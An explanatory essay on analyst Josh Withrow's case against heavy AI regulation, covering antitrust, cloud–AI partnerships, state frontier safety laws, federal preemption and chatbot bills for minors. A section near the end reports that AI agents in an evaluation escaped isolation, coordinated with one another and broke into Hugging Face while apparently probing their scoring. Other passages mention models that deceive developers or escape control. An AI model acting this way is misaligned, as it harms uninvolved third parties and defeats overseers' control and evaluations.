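# Josh Withrow's free-market case against heavy state and federal AI regulation

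## Who is Josh Withrow, and why does he prefer competition to regulation?

Josh Withrow is an American technology policy analyst and a resident fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. He writes mostly about antitrust, online speech, internet age checks and website liability, and more recently about children and AI chatbots. He generally thinks governments should be slow to write special rules for a young technology, because competition, existing law and users' choices will deal with many of its harms at a lower cost. Congress and state legislatures are now deciding how far to apply that view to artificial intelligence.

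He has a master's degree in medieval studies and a bachelor's degree in classics and history, according to *Josh Withrow*, a speaker page from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. He worked as a senior policy analyst at FreedomWorks, a small-government advocacy group, and then as director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, before joining R Street in February 2022. Much of his work listed in NTU's *Publications* is on antitrust, and in the titles he attacks bills against "Big Tech" and argues that the government should bear the burden of proof in merger cases. All the listed work predates ChatGPT, so he had formed his views on competition in disputes over Amazon, Google and Facebook before he applied them to AI.

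The R Street Institute, founded in 2012, describes itself as committed to classical liberalism and has offices in five states besides its Washington headquarters. Much of its writing on AI bills comes from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow and Withrow's colleague, and the two men's arguments are easy to confuse. US tax law requires charities like R Street to disclose their revenue and spending in public annual returns, but not the names of their donors, so the returns don't show how much technology companies contribute.

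### The general argument

Withrow makes his case across letters to regulators, testimony and newspaper articles, and it starts from the difficulty of prediction. In a comment for the R Street Institute in March 2022, he told the federal antitrust agencies that both officials and private forecasters have a poor record of predicting how fast-moving industries will develop, and that large firms have vanished within a few years when they missed a change in technology. He concluded that the agencies should show "caution and humility" before they act on harms that have not happened yet.

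R Street also argues, somewhat differently, that early rules are based on worst cases. *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, its article about a Senate bill on chatbots, argues that lawmakers focus on a small number of terrible outcomes and ignore the benefits. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress for a pause on what he called premature AI regulation. Withrow's signed antitrust comments make the narrower point about forecasting.

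If nobody can foresee how a technology will develop, nobody can know that waiting to regulate it will be safe. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock discuss Thierer's "permissionless innovation", under which the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, as one possible answer to AI. They agree that regulating AI well will be unusually hard. But the institute LawAI, introducing their essay, draws the opposite conclusion from that difficulty. It argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful systems, so they can't wait until the systems arrive to begin. This argument assumes that such systems are possible, and it is stronger for harms that can't be undone than for problems like a badly designed shopping app, which don't require years of preparation.

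Withrow also objects to vague legal duties, an argument he made most fully about children's websites. Withrow (2024), in *Testimony in Opposition to S. 289*, opposed a Vermont bill that imposed a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to users. Those harms included "emotional distress" and "excessive or compulsive use". A company that cannot tell what such terms cover, and that faces large fines for violations, will restrict more than the law requires. It will remove lawful material about mental health along with dangerous material, because its filters cannot account for context, and it will either treat every user as a child or check everyone's age. An AI developer under an equally vague duty would presumably make its model refuse more questions. The problem is smaller when a rule is specific, such as one that requires a company to publish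 a test result.

The best-known free-market argument against technology rules is that compliance costs favor large firms. A legal department costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the burden per customer falls as the company grows. This argument comes from Withrow's colleagues, chiefly Thierer. Withrow does not make it in his merger comments or Vermont testimony. Economists have measured this part of the free-market case better than any other.

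Their main test has been the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had hardly any users. The economists worried more about the apps that were never launched, since it is hard to predict which new apps will become hits. Using a model, they estimated the long-run loss to consumers at about a third. The study largely compares the market before and after the law, so other changes in the app market could explain part of the drop.

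To see who gained, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

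So the argument has real support, but it applies unevenly to AI. GDPR covered almost anyone who handled personal data, including a single programmer with a free app, for whom even a modest legal bill was a reason to quit. A safety rule for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, falls on companies that already spend enormous sums on training, and a legislature can exempt everyone else by setting a threshold. Rules for every business that uses an algorithm in hiring or lending are much more like GDPR, so the two studies should worry a legislator considering them. Neither study measures the harm that a law prevents. That omission is serious for privacy law and would be more serious for a rule against catastrophic accidents.

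In Vermont, Withrow pointed to alternatives to new rules, including parental controls on devices, browsers and home networks, and media literacy lessons in schools. In antitrust, he points to existing law and competition from rivals. These remedies suit harms that users can see and avoid. They do less for a job applicant rejected by an employer's software, who did not choose the software and may never learn it was used.

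### Mergers and the consumer welfare standard

Withrow has developed his case furthest in antitrust, his stated research area. For decades, American courts have judged mergers by whether they are likely to hurt buyers, a test known as the consumer welfare standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Lina Khan, whom President Biden chose to lead the FTC in 2021, belonged to a school that wanted to protect the competitive process itself and saw corporate size as a danger.

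Withrow opposed Khan from the start. Weeks after her appointment, he warned Republicans who were angry at Big Tech that any new power they gave the FTC would pass to progressives, in the Washington Examiner op-ed *Biden's far-left antitrust policy* (2021). He has since criticized his own side as well. R Street Institute's *Trump can make Big Tech great again* quotes him as saying that populist conservatives share Khan's "big is bad" logic and end up with similar policies. His claim has some support, since Andrew Ferguson, President Trump's choice to succeed Khan, kept her merger guidelines in force in February 2025.

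In R Street Institute's *Biden Admin.'s New Antitrust Push Hurts Consumers, Critics Say*, Withrow argued that courts applying the consumer welfare standard may count harm to quality and innovation as well as higher prices. He therefore called it a straw man to say the standard is only about prices, as its critics often do. A standard limited to prices would be nearly useless for a free chatbot.

In R Street Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC)* (2023), Withrow attacked the guidelines while they were still a draft, writing that a firm with as little as 30 percent of a market could be presumed guilty over almost any acquisition. That overstates the draft's market-share rule, which also required the merger to raise a standard index of concentration by more than 100 points. The index adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a merger of firms with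 shares *a* and *b* raises it by 2*ab*. A firm with 30 percent would trigger the presumption by buying a rival with 2 percent (a rise of 120), but not one with 1 percent (a rise of 60). The companies could also rebut the presumption with evidence. Withrow's objection to a separate guideline against deals that "entrench or extend a dominant position" was stronger, because that guideline had no such numerical test and could reach purchases outside the buyer's own market.

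These objections rest on what economists call error-cost analysis. Suppose a deal has a probability *p* of doing harm *H*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. Blocking it makes sense only if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. Withrow in effect claims that officials estimate *p* badly in new industries and underestimate *B*.

Withrow's argument about the size of *B* relies on venture capital. Investors fund startups hoping to sell their stakes later, and in his 2022 R Street comment he wrote that startups succeed through acquisition more than ten times as often as through private growth or a stock market listing. If enforcers deter buyers, he argued, fewer investors will fund startups, and even a few months' delay can end a sale. His figure comes from a TechCrunch article by Jeff Farrah, then general counsel of the venture capital industry's trade association. It describes how startups are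 sold, but doesn't show how many sales a stricter policy would prevent or whether another buyer would come forward when the largest firms could not. Withrow acknowledged that a company may buy a rival to shut it down, but called the evidence for this in technology "scarce at best".

### The AI partnerships

Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are an awkward case for this framework because neither company acquires the other. Training a large model takes more computing power than a young company can pay for, so a cloud company supplies the money. In return, according to ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025), it typically receives equity, a share of revenue and a promise that the developer will use its cloud. Much of the investment therefore comes back to the cloud company as payment for computing.

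By the end of 2024, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Google had also invested in Anthropic, and in early 2025 it owned about 14 percent of the company, with no voting rights or board seat.

Khan's FTC opened an inquiry into the three partnerships in January 2024, using a power to demand documents without accusing anyone of breaking the law. O'Brien (2024) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into artificial intelligence deals such as Microsoft's OpenAI partnership* that she wanted to know whether the ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access". The staff published their findings on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. Weber and Levesque (2025) note in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the findings included details of the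 deals that the companies had kept private. The cloud companies had obtained consultation rights, some control and some exclusivity, and the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff saw three possible dangers: other developers might lose access to computing power and engineers, the partnered developers might find it costly to switch clouds, and the cloud companies might learn technical and business secrets that their rivals could not. The staff did not conclude that any deal was illegal.

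The two Republican commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the study but rejected its section on possible dangers (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). *Eyes on AI*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, quotes their advice to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", since the study was quick and covered only three deals. Withrow makes a very similar complaint about officials who forecast. Yet the same two commissioners also wanted to keep Big Tech incumbents from controlling AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat.

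Withrow has written often about the FTC, but the only remark found from him on these partnerships is half a sentence in the 2023 R Street comment. He cited OpenAI's ability to compete with Google and Meta "even before partnering with Microsoft" as proof that newcomers can challenge large incumbents. But Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. Before that investment, OpenAI had published notable research but had no product that could take users from Google. Its history is better evidence that a newcomer could challenge one large incumbent with money and computers from another.

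Critics of the deals base their case on that dependence. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold advantages in data, talent and routes to customers as well as in computing, so a developer who stops relying on them for one of these still relies on them for another. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from a research center at Georgetown University, argues that if enforcers wait until the harm is plain, the incumbents may already have extended their power across the industry. This point about timing is the hardest for Withrow to answer. The error-cost formula can account for it, because a harm that lasts because the market can no longer correct it makes *H* much larger.

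Defenders answer that the deals finance rivals. ITIF argues that cloud companies compete too hard to deny developers computing power, so the partnerships are unlikely to break antitrust law. Barnett (2026), a legal scholar, points to the billions in investment and hundreds of millions of users that the market has attracted since late 2022. Without the cloud companies' money, Google might well have faced weaker competition in AI models. Two competing cloud companies back Anthropic, which makes it a poor example of capture by one.

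Events since the staff report support the defenders on exclusivity. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 percent but gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. A month later, it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. Developers have gained a choice among the large cloud companies but not much independence from them, and their spending commitments have grown. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion.

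Antitrust enforcers may have contributed to the loosening, which makes it harder to credit the market alone. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025) reported in March 2025, in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe*, that the FTC under Ferguson was continuing a broad investigation of Microsoft. The investigation covered the OpenAI investment, according to Redmondmag's *Trump Administration Continues Sweeping FTC Probe into Microsoft* (2025). By contrast, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a review of earlier FTC actions that unduly burden AI innovation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025), a free-market group, welcomed the recommendation.

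In May 2026, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the dominant builders of models in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They worried about smaller companies that build applications on those models and then find the model's owner selling a competing product. They want to ban unjust discrimination in price, speed and quality of service. Withrow opposed a similar idea for online platforms in 2022, when Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed to stop the largest ones from favoring their own products. She and Senator Chuck Grassley reintroduced a revised version of that bill in 2026, the Washington Examiner reported.

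## Should Congress override state AI laws?

States have written most of the American law aimed specifically at AI because Congress has passed little of its own. Congress could override much of that state law through federal preemption, its power to make federal law displace state law on a subject. Withrow wants some preemption, but in June 2026 he opposed the deal the White House was reportedly negotiating to get it.

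The dispute is mainly about laws meant to prevent disasters from frontier models and laws on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system unlawfully treats people differently in decisions such as hiring or lending.

### California and Colorado

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down completely, and test whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required yearly outside audits. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure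 and biological weapons among the dangers he had in mind.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, complaining that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He had a point, since you can't tell from the cost of training a model whether a customer uses it for recipes or for running a power grid. But someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a general-purpose assistant, so a rule based on the customer's intended use would miss the cases that worried Wiener.

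A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and took effect on January 1, 2026. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and leave employees free to report safety concerns. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no yearly outside audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model, so a company with a weak framework probably complies as long as it follows that framework.

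Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It required companies that built or used "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. High-risk systems were those with a substantial role in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. According to SIIA's *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed*, companies that used these systems also had to keep a risk management policy, assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial change, and inform the people affected. The digital rights group EFF liked the assessments because they make a company look for problems before a victim comes forward. It also wanted individuals to be able to sue.

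Colorado's original AI act never took effect. The legislature first postponed it and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the mandatory impact assessments. But the law firm Goodwin thinks companies may continue doing them, because the new law covers more of finance and healthcare and stops companies from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

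The R Street Institute opposed SB 1047, and its *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* argued that Colorado's paperwork would burden small and open-source developers most. Withrow himself has made no known statement on SB 1047 or Colorado's act, and his only known article on AI preemption does not mention SB 53.

### The 2025 moratorium

The 2025 moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state laws aimed at AI, would have blocked both kinds of law. It passed the House in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that the ban would have covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include ordinary statistical scoring. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy. They could also have applied general laws, such as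 those against fraud, if those laws treated AI the same way as other systems that do a comparable job.

Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. The sponsors therefore turned the ban into a condition on new federal broadband money. They also renamed it a "temporary pause" and cut it to five years, as LawAI recounts.

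The moratorium failed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated. Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes her as saying that until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The Senate then voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection of the federal effort. The margin overstates the opposition, though, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, voted to remove it once he had lost. Blackburn also objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own, which left room for preemption afterward.

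### From the White House to Anthropic's draft

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 through the annual defense bill. Reason (2025) reported that Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed this as federal overreach, and that the House majority leader conceded the bill was not the best place for it. President Trump then signed an executive order in December calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026).

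An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue that these laws interfere with commerce between states. LawAI expects the main frontier safety laws to survive that argument, although a law that favored a state's own developers probably would not. In Colorado, a federal lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the reason was that a replacement law was likely, so the stay is weak evidence about the merits of the challenge.

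On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and, in return, require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

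Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the companies and could be paid by them. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

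Hashim wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that this would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

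Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that they will investigate more than they legislate, which would leave the states to add more laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

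### Withrow's objection to the June deal

Withrow and Thierer published R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) on June 11. According to press reports, the White House was offering technology companies preemption of some state AI laws if they supported three other bills: the Kids Online Safety Act, the App Store Accountability Act and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with digital copies of a person's likeness. The deal came close to the terms that Blackburn, one of the negotiators, had set a year earlier.

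The two men call it a bad deal mainly because of the three bills it includes. They think the bills violate the First Amendment, threaten privacy and would raise compliance costs across the internet. They prefer the safety controls that companies such as Apple, Google and OpenAI already offer to families.

They also doubted that the companies would get much in return. The AI part of the deal was still unknown, but it seemed unlikely to preempt state law comprehensively. They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, in which existing state rules stand, many new ones follow, and Congress adds its own requirements.

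The answer depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, so a company that faced rules in ten states would now face eleven sets of rules. If Congress instead sets a ceiling, states may not go further, and the company has one set to follow. Some child safety groups want a floor, the arrangement Withrow fears. *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy*, from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), calls for a federal baseline that states can build on "within reason". Withrow is right that a floor doesn't produce uniformity, unless it satisfies the states so well that they stop legislating.

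Other supporters of preemption agreed with him about the deal. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) calls removing the moratorium a mistake, but warns that tying these issues together could sabotage the debate on each. Loesel's *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (2026) describes the deal as trading free expression online for free markets.

The article's reasoning about the courts has a gap. If judges struck down the three bills, as Withrow and Thierer seem to expect, the preemption might survive alone, which would be a rather good result for the companies. Withrow and Thierer would presumably answer that the "protracted litigation" they predict would still burden companies, which would have to prepare to comply while the cases went on and could lose some of them.

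Withrow also doesn't say in the article what supporters of preemption should offer instead. They have repeatedly failed to pass it on its own, and a Democratic Congress will probably ask for more than Blackburn did. Still, if the bills are as harmful to speech as Withrow believes, he is consistent in rejecting them and tolerating the state laws. He evidently cares more about online speech than about regulatory relief for AI companies.

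### Do differing state laws cost much?

Even some opponents of the moratorium, such as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accept that federal preemption would in principle simplify compliance, because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty (ARI, 2025). The two sides disagree about how large the savings would be.

The cost of complying with state AI laws depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. If they overlap, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere and pay roughly what complying with that law alone would cost. If every state wants its own forms, audits and definitions, the total approaches the sum of what each law would cost separately. Laws that contradict each other can cost even more, because the company may need a separate product for each state.

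Frazier and Thierer emphasize that there were more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025. Most bills never become law, and many of these would not have applied to AI developers. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state bills published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, found that most don't regulate how AI systems are built. That is awkward for both sides, because preemption limited to model development would do little about most state laws, while broader preemption would extend to matters that states have always handled.

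Their example of a costly patchwork is a pair of frontier safety bills in New York and Illinois. They said the bills' reporting and audit costs would add up "especially for smaller labs and startups". But a defense of such laws in Lawfare points out that New York's bill, the RAISE Act, applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. Few startups spend that much. New York later amended its act to follow California's SB 53 closely, so the largest developers can reuse much of their work in both states.

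The case for a federal override is stronger for laws on hiring and lending, which affect ordinary businesses and differ more from state to state. Polis, who signed Colorado's original act, later supported the moratorium. But Colorado corrected its mistake before anyone had to comply, and Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that legislators elsewhere tried again with narrower bills after governors blocked broad ones.

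Withrow and Thierer don't estimate what the patchwork of state AI laws costs. The GDPR studies can't provide an estimate, because the GDPR was uniform across the European Union. The studies do suggest that Congress could remove the patchwork and still burden startups with a badly written national law.

### Would people lose protection?

Forty state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in May 2025 to reject the moratorium, arguing that it would destroy reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms. State legislators also objected, and Lawfare cites an open letter from 62 of them in 32 states defending state AI laws. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a legislator's reply to Frazier and Thierer from the New York State Senate, accuses them of exaggerating the cost of regulation and playing down the harm of having none.

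Frazier and Thierer answer that the moratorium would have left many laws in place, including civil rights, consumer protection and product liability law. They quote the Massachusetts attorney general's advice that existing state laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. They add that Congress has overridden state rules before without writing a replacement, as when the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access.

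This is a reasonable answer for discrimination. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not software made the choice. But the applicants would lose any state rule that makes the employer tell them about the software. Frazier and Thierer suggest that states could strengthen their general laws for all automated decision-making in lending. But the moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems, so a court might have blocked those changes too, unless they also applied to decisions made without such systems.

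Their answer is much weaker for frontier safety. No general state law requires a company to publish its plans for a model that escapes control, and a state could hardly write one that treats AI "the same" as other technology, because no other technology presents this problem. The moratorium would have ruled out SB 53 without replacing it. An internet tax ban is a poor precedent because it deprives states of revenue but doesn't leave anyone exposed to an accident.

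Legal scholars have looked for a middle ground. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper concludes that universal preemption is probably unnecessary for now, and suggests that Congress start with national security risks while states experiment. The White House has proposed to preempt only state laws that impose an "undue burden", a phrase from interstate commerce case law. Just Security objects that the courts have never made clear when a burden becomes undue. Instead of dealing with differing state laws, companies would then face years of lawsuits over which of those laws still apply. That should trouble Withrow, because he dislikes vague legal standards.

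### Catastrophic risk and the Hugging Face break-in

The June article does not mention catastrophic risk, and the user controls it recommends can't help people harmed by a system they never chose to use.

This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face was neither running the test nor using the agents, so it could not have avoided the experiment by changing a setting or choosing a different product.

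Withrow could fairly reply that SB 53 was already in force and didn't prevent the break-in. The law may not have required a report of it either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. Whether the break-in qualifies is debatable. A supporter of SB 1047 would say that the incident shows the need for the outside audits that Newsom vetoed, although an audit might have missed the problem too.

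He could also point to lawsuits, which give companies a reason to be careful without requiring legislators to predict the future. California sued OpenAI in November, the Los Angeles Times reported, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. But lawsuits come after the damage, and a company that can pay for a break-in at another company may be unable to pay for a disaster that kills thousands of people, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should.

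Catastrophic risk is also one of the better arguments for a federal law, since a model built in California can do harm in every other state. Someone worried about that risk could accept preemption of SB 53 if Congress first passed a frontier standard at least as strong. Withrow and Thierer ask for "some degree" of preemption but don't say whether they would accept such a standard in exchange.

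## Should the law keep minors away from AI chatbots?

Withrow thinks parents should decide whether a child uses an AI chatbot, and he opposes bills that would take that choice away from them. He made nearly the same arguments in earlier debates over social media. They are more convincing as objections to age checks than as a response to the suicides that prompted the bills.

### The bills in Congress

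Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) in October of that year. Its original text would have required anyone using a general chatbot, including an adult who only wanted help with a spreadsheet, to have an account and prove their age. Companies would also have had to bar people under 18 from companion chatbots, which simulate a personal or emotional relationship, but minors could still have used other chatbots.

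Hawley's office announced that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. The amended version is much narrower, since only users of companion chatbots would have to prove their age. They could do so through a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store that had already checked their identity document. But it also raises the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, and it still does not let parents consent on a child's behalf.

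The new definition covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship and also shows lasting affection, engages with a user's emotional disclosures, or plays a persistent character. A general assistant that remembers a lonely teenager's earlier conversations and responds warmly might qualify. EFF said the amendment dealt with some of the group's broadest concerns but left serious problems for privacy, speech and parental choice.

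Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a rival, the CHATBOT Act, in April 2026. It would let minors open accounts with a parent's consent. Companies would have to give those accounts the strongest safety settings by default and refer suicidal children to crisis services, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. If the child belonged to a family account, the company would also have to alert the parent. EFF objects to this bill too, in an article by Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

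Senator Jon Husted has moved away from strict controls. His first CHAT Act, in September 2025, would have kept minors off companion chatbots unless a parent registered the account. In July 2026 he and Senator Andy Kim introduced a version that lets users state their own age and sets different rules for different kinds of chatbots. It would also bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

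The GUARD Act reached the Senate calendar on May 11, 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the CHATBOT Act by voice vote in August, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The House passed a separate children's package, the KIDS Act, on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In October, Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described the two chambers as still divided.

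### What states require

States have moved faster. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August, and those that became law vary widely in how much they restrict.

The most common approach is a crisis rule. California's SB 243 makes operators of companion chatbots refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and report each year how often they did so. Operators must also remind minors every three hours to take a break. Oregon, Georgia, Washington and several other states have similar crisis rules.

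Other laws regulate a chatbot's design or role. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits giving children points and rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Illinois and Nevada regulate AI in licensed mental health care, and Utah encourages companies to involve licensed therapists in developing mental health chatbots. Bans have had less success. California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept minors off many companion chatbots, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Michigan and Oklahoma have considered age verification.

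Withrow has praised Idaho's SB 1227, a very different state law that directs public schools to set guidelines for teaching students how generative AI works and how to use it safely.

### Withrow's case against the GUARD Act

Withrow wrote the R Street Institute article on the GUARD Act. It appeared on April 29, the day before the committee vote, so it addresses the bill's earlier, broader text. He argues that the bill would violate the right of adults and minors to receive speech, and that the government has less restrictive ways to protect children. He also argues that identity checks would endanger everyone's privacy and that a ban would deprive teenagers of a useful tool. In June he spoke on an ITIF panel about the GUARD and CHATBOT Acts, *How to Protect Kids From Chatbots Without Bans*.

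Withrow's account of the bill is not quite accurate. He says it would ban minors from any companion chatbot that "provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". Those words, which describe nearly every modern chatbot, are only half of the original definition. The other half required that the chatbot's design encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. He then argues against "an outright ban on minors' access to generative AI", which the bill did not contain.

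His worry about its reach still had some basis. R Street Institute's *Coalition outlines concerns over the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (2025), a coalition letter about the first CHAT Act, argued that a similar definition could cover ChatGPT, Apple's Siri and even characters in video games. Companies facing large fines would have had a reason to read the definition broadly. The committee's amendment reduced this problem and removed Withrow's best example of excess, the age check for every chatbot user.

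On the benefits, he cites a Pew Research Center poll in which most American teenagers said they used chatbots and more reported a positive effect on their lives than a negative one. The Cato Institute (2026), apparently citing the same survey, says that over half use chatbots for schoolwork. These figures are a good argument against banning general chatbots. They are much weaker evidence about companion chatbots, because a student who gets help with algebra isn't necessarily using one. A survey of typical teenagers also can't measure a rare but fatal harm.

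### Do minors have a right to use a chatbot?

Withrow (2025) set out his constitutional argument more fully a year earlier in *Testimony in Opposition to H 5219*, against a Rhode Island bill that would have required social media companies to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. (The bill was actually H 5291, the number used in the body of the testimony.) He relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court rejected limits on indecent material online because they burdened adults when less restrictive methods might have worked as well. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law on selling violent video games to minors, and Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that the state could punish companies for conveying protected speech to children just in case their parents disapproved.

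Withrow argued that the Rhode Island bill would fail because parental controls are a less restrictive method. He also pointed out that courts had blocked similar laws in Ohio, Mississippi and Utah.

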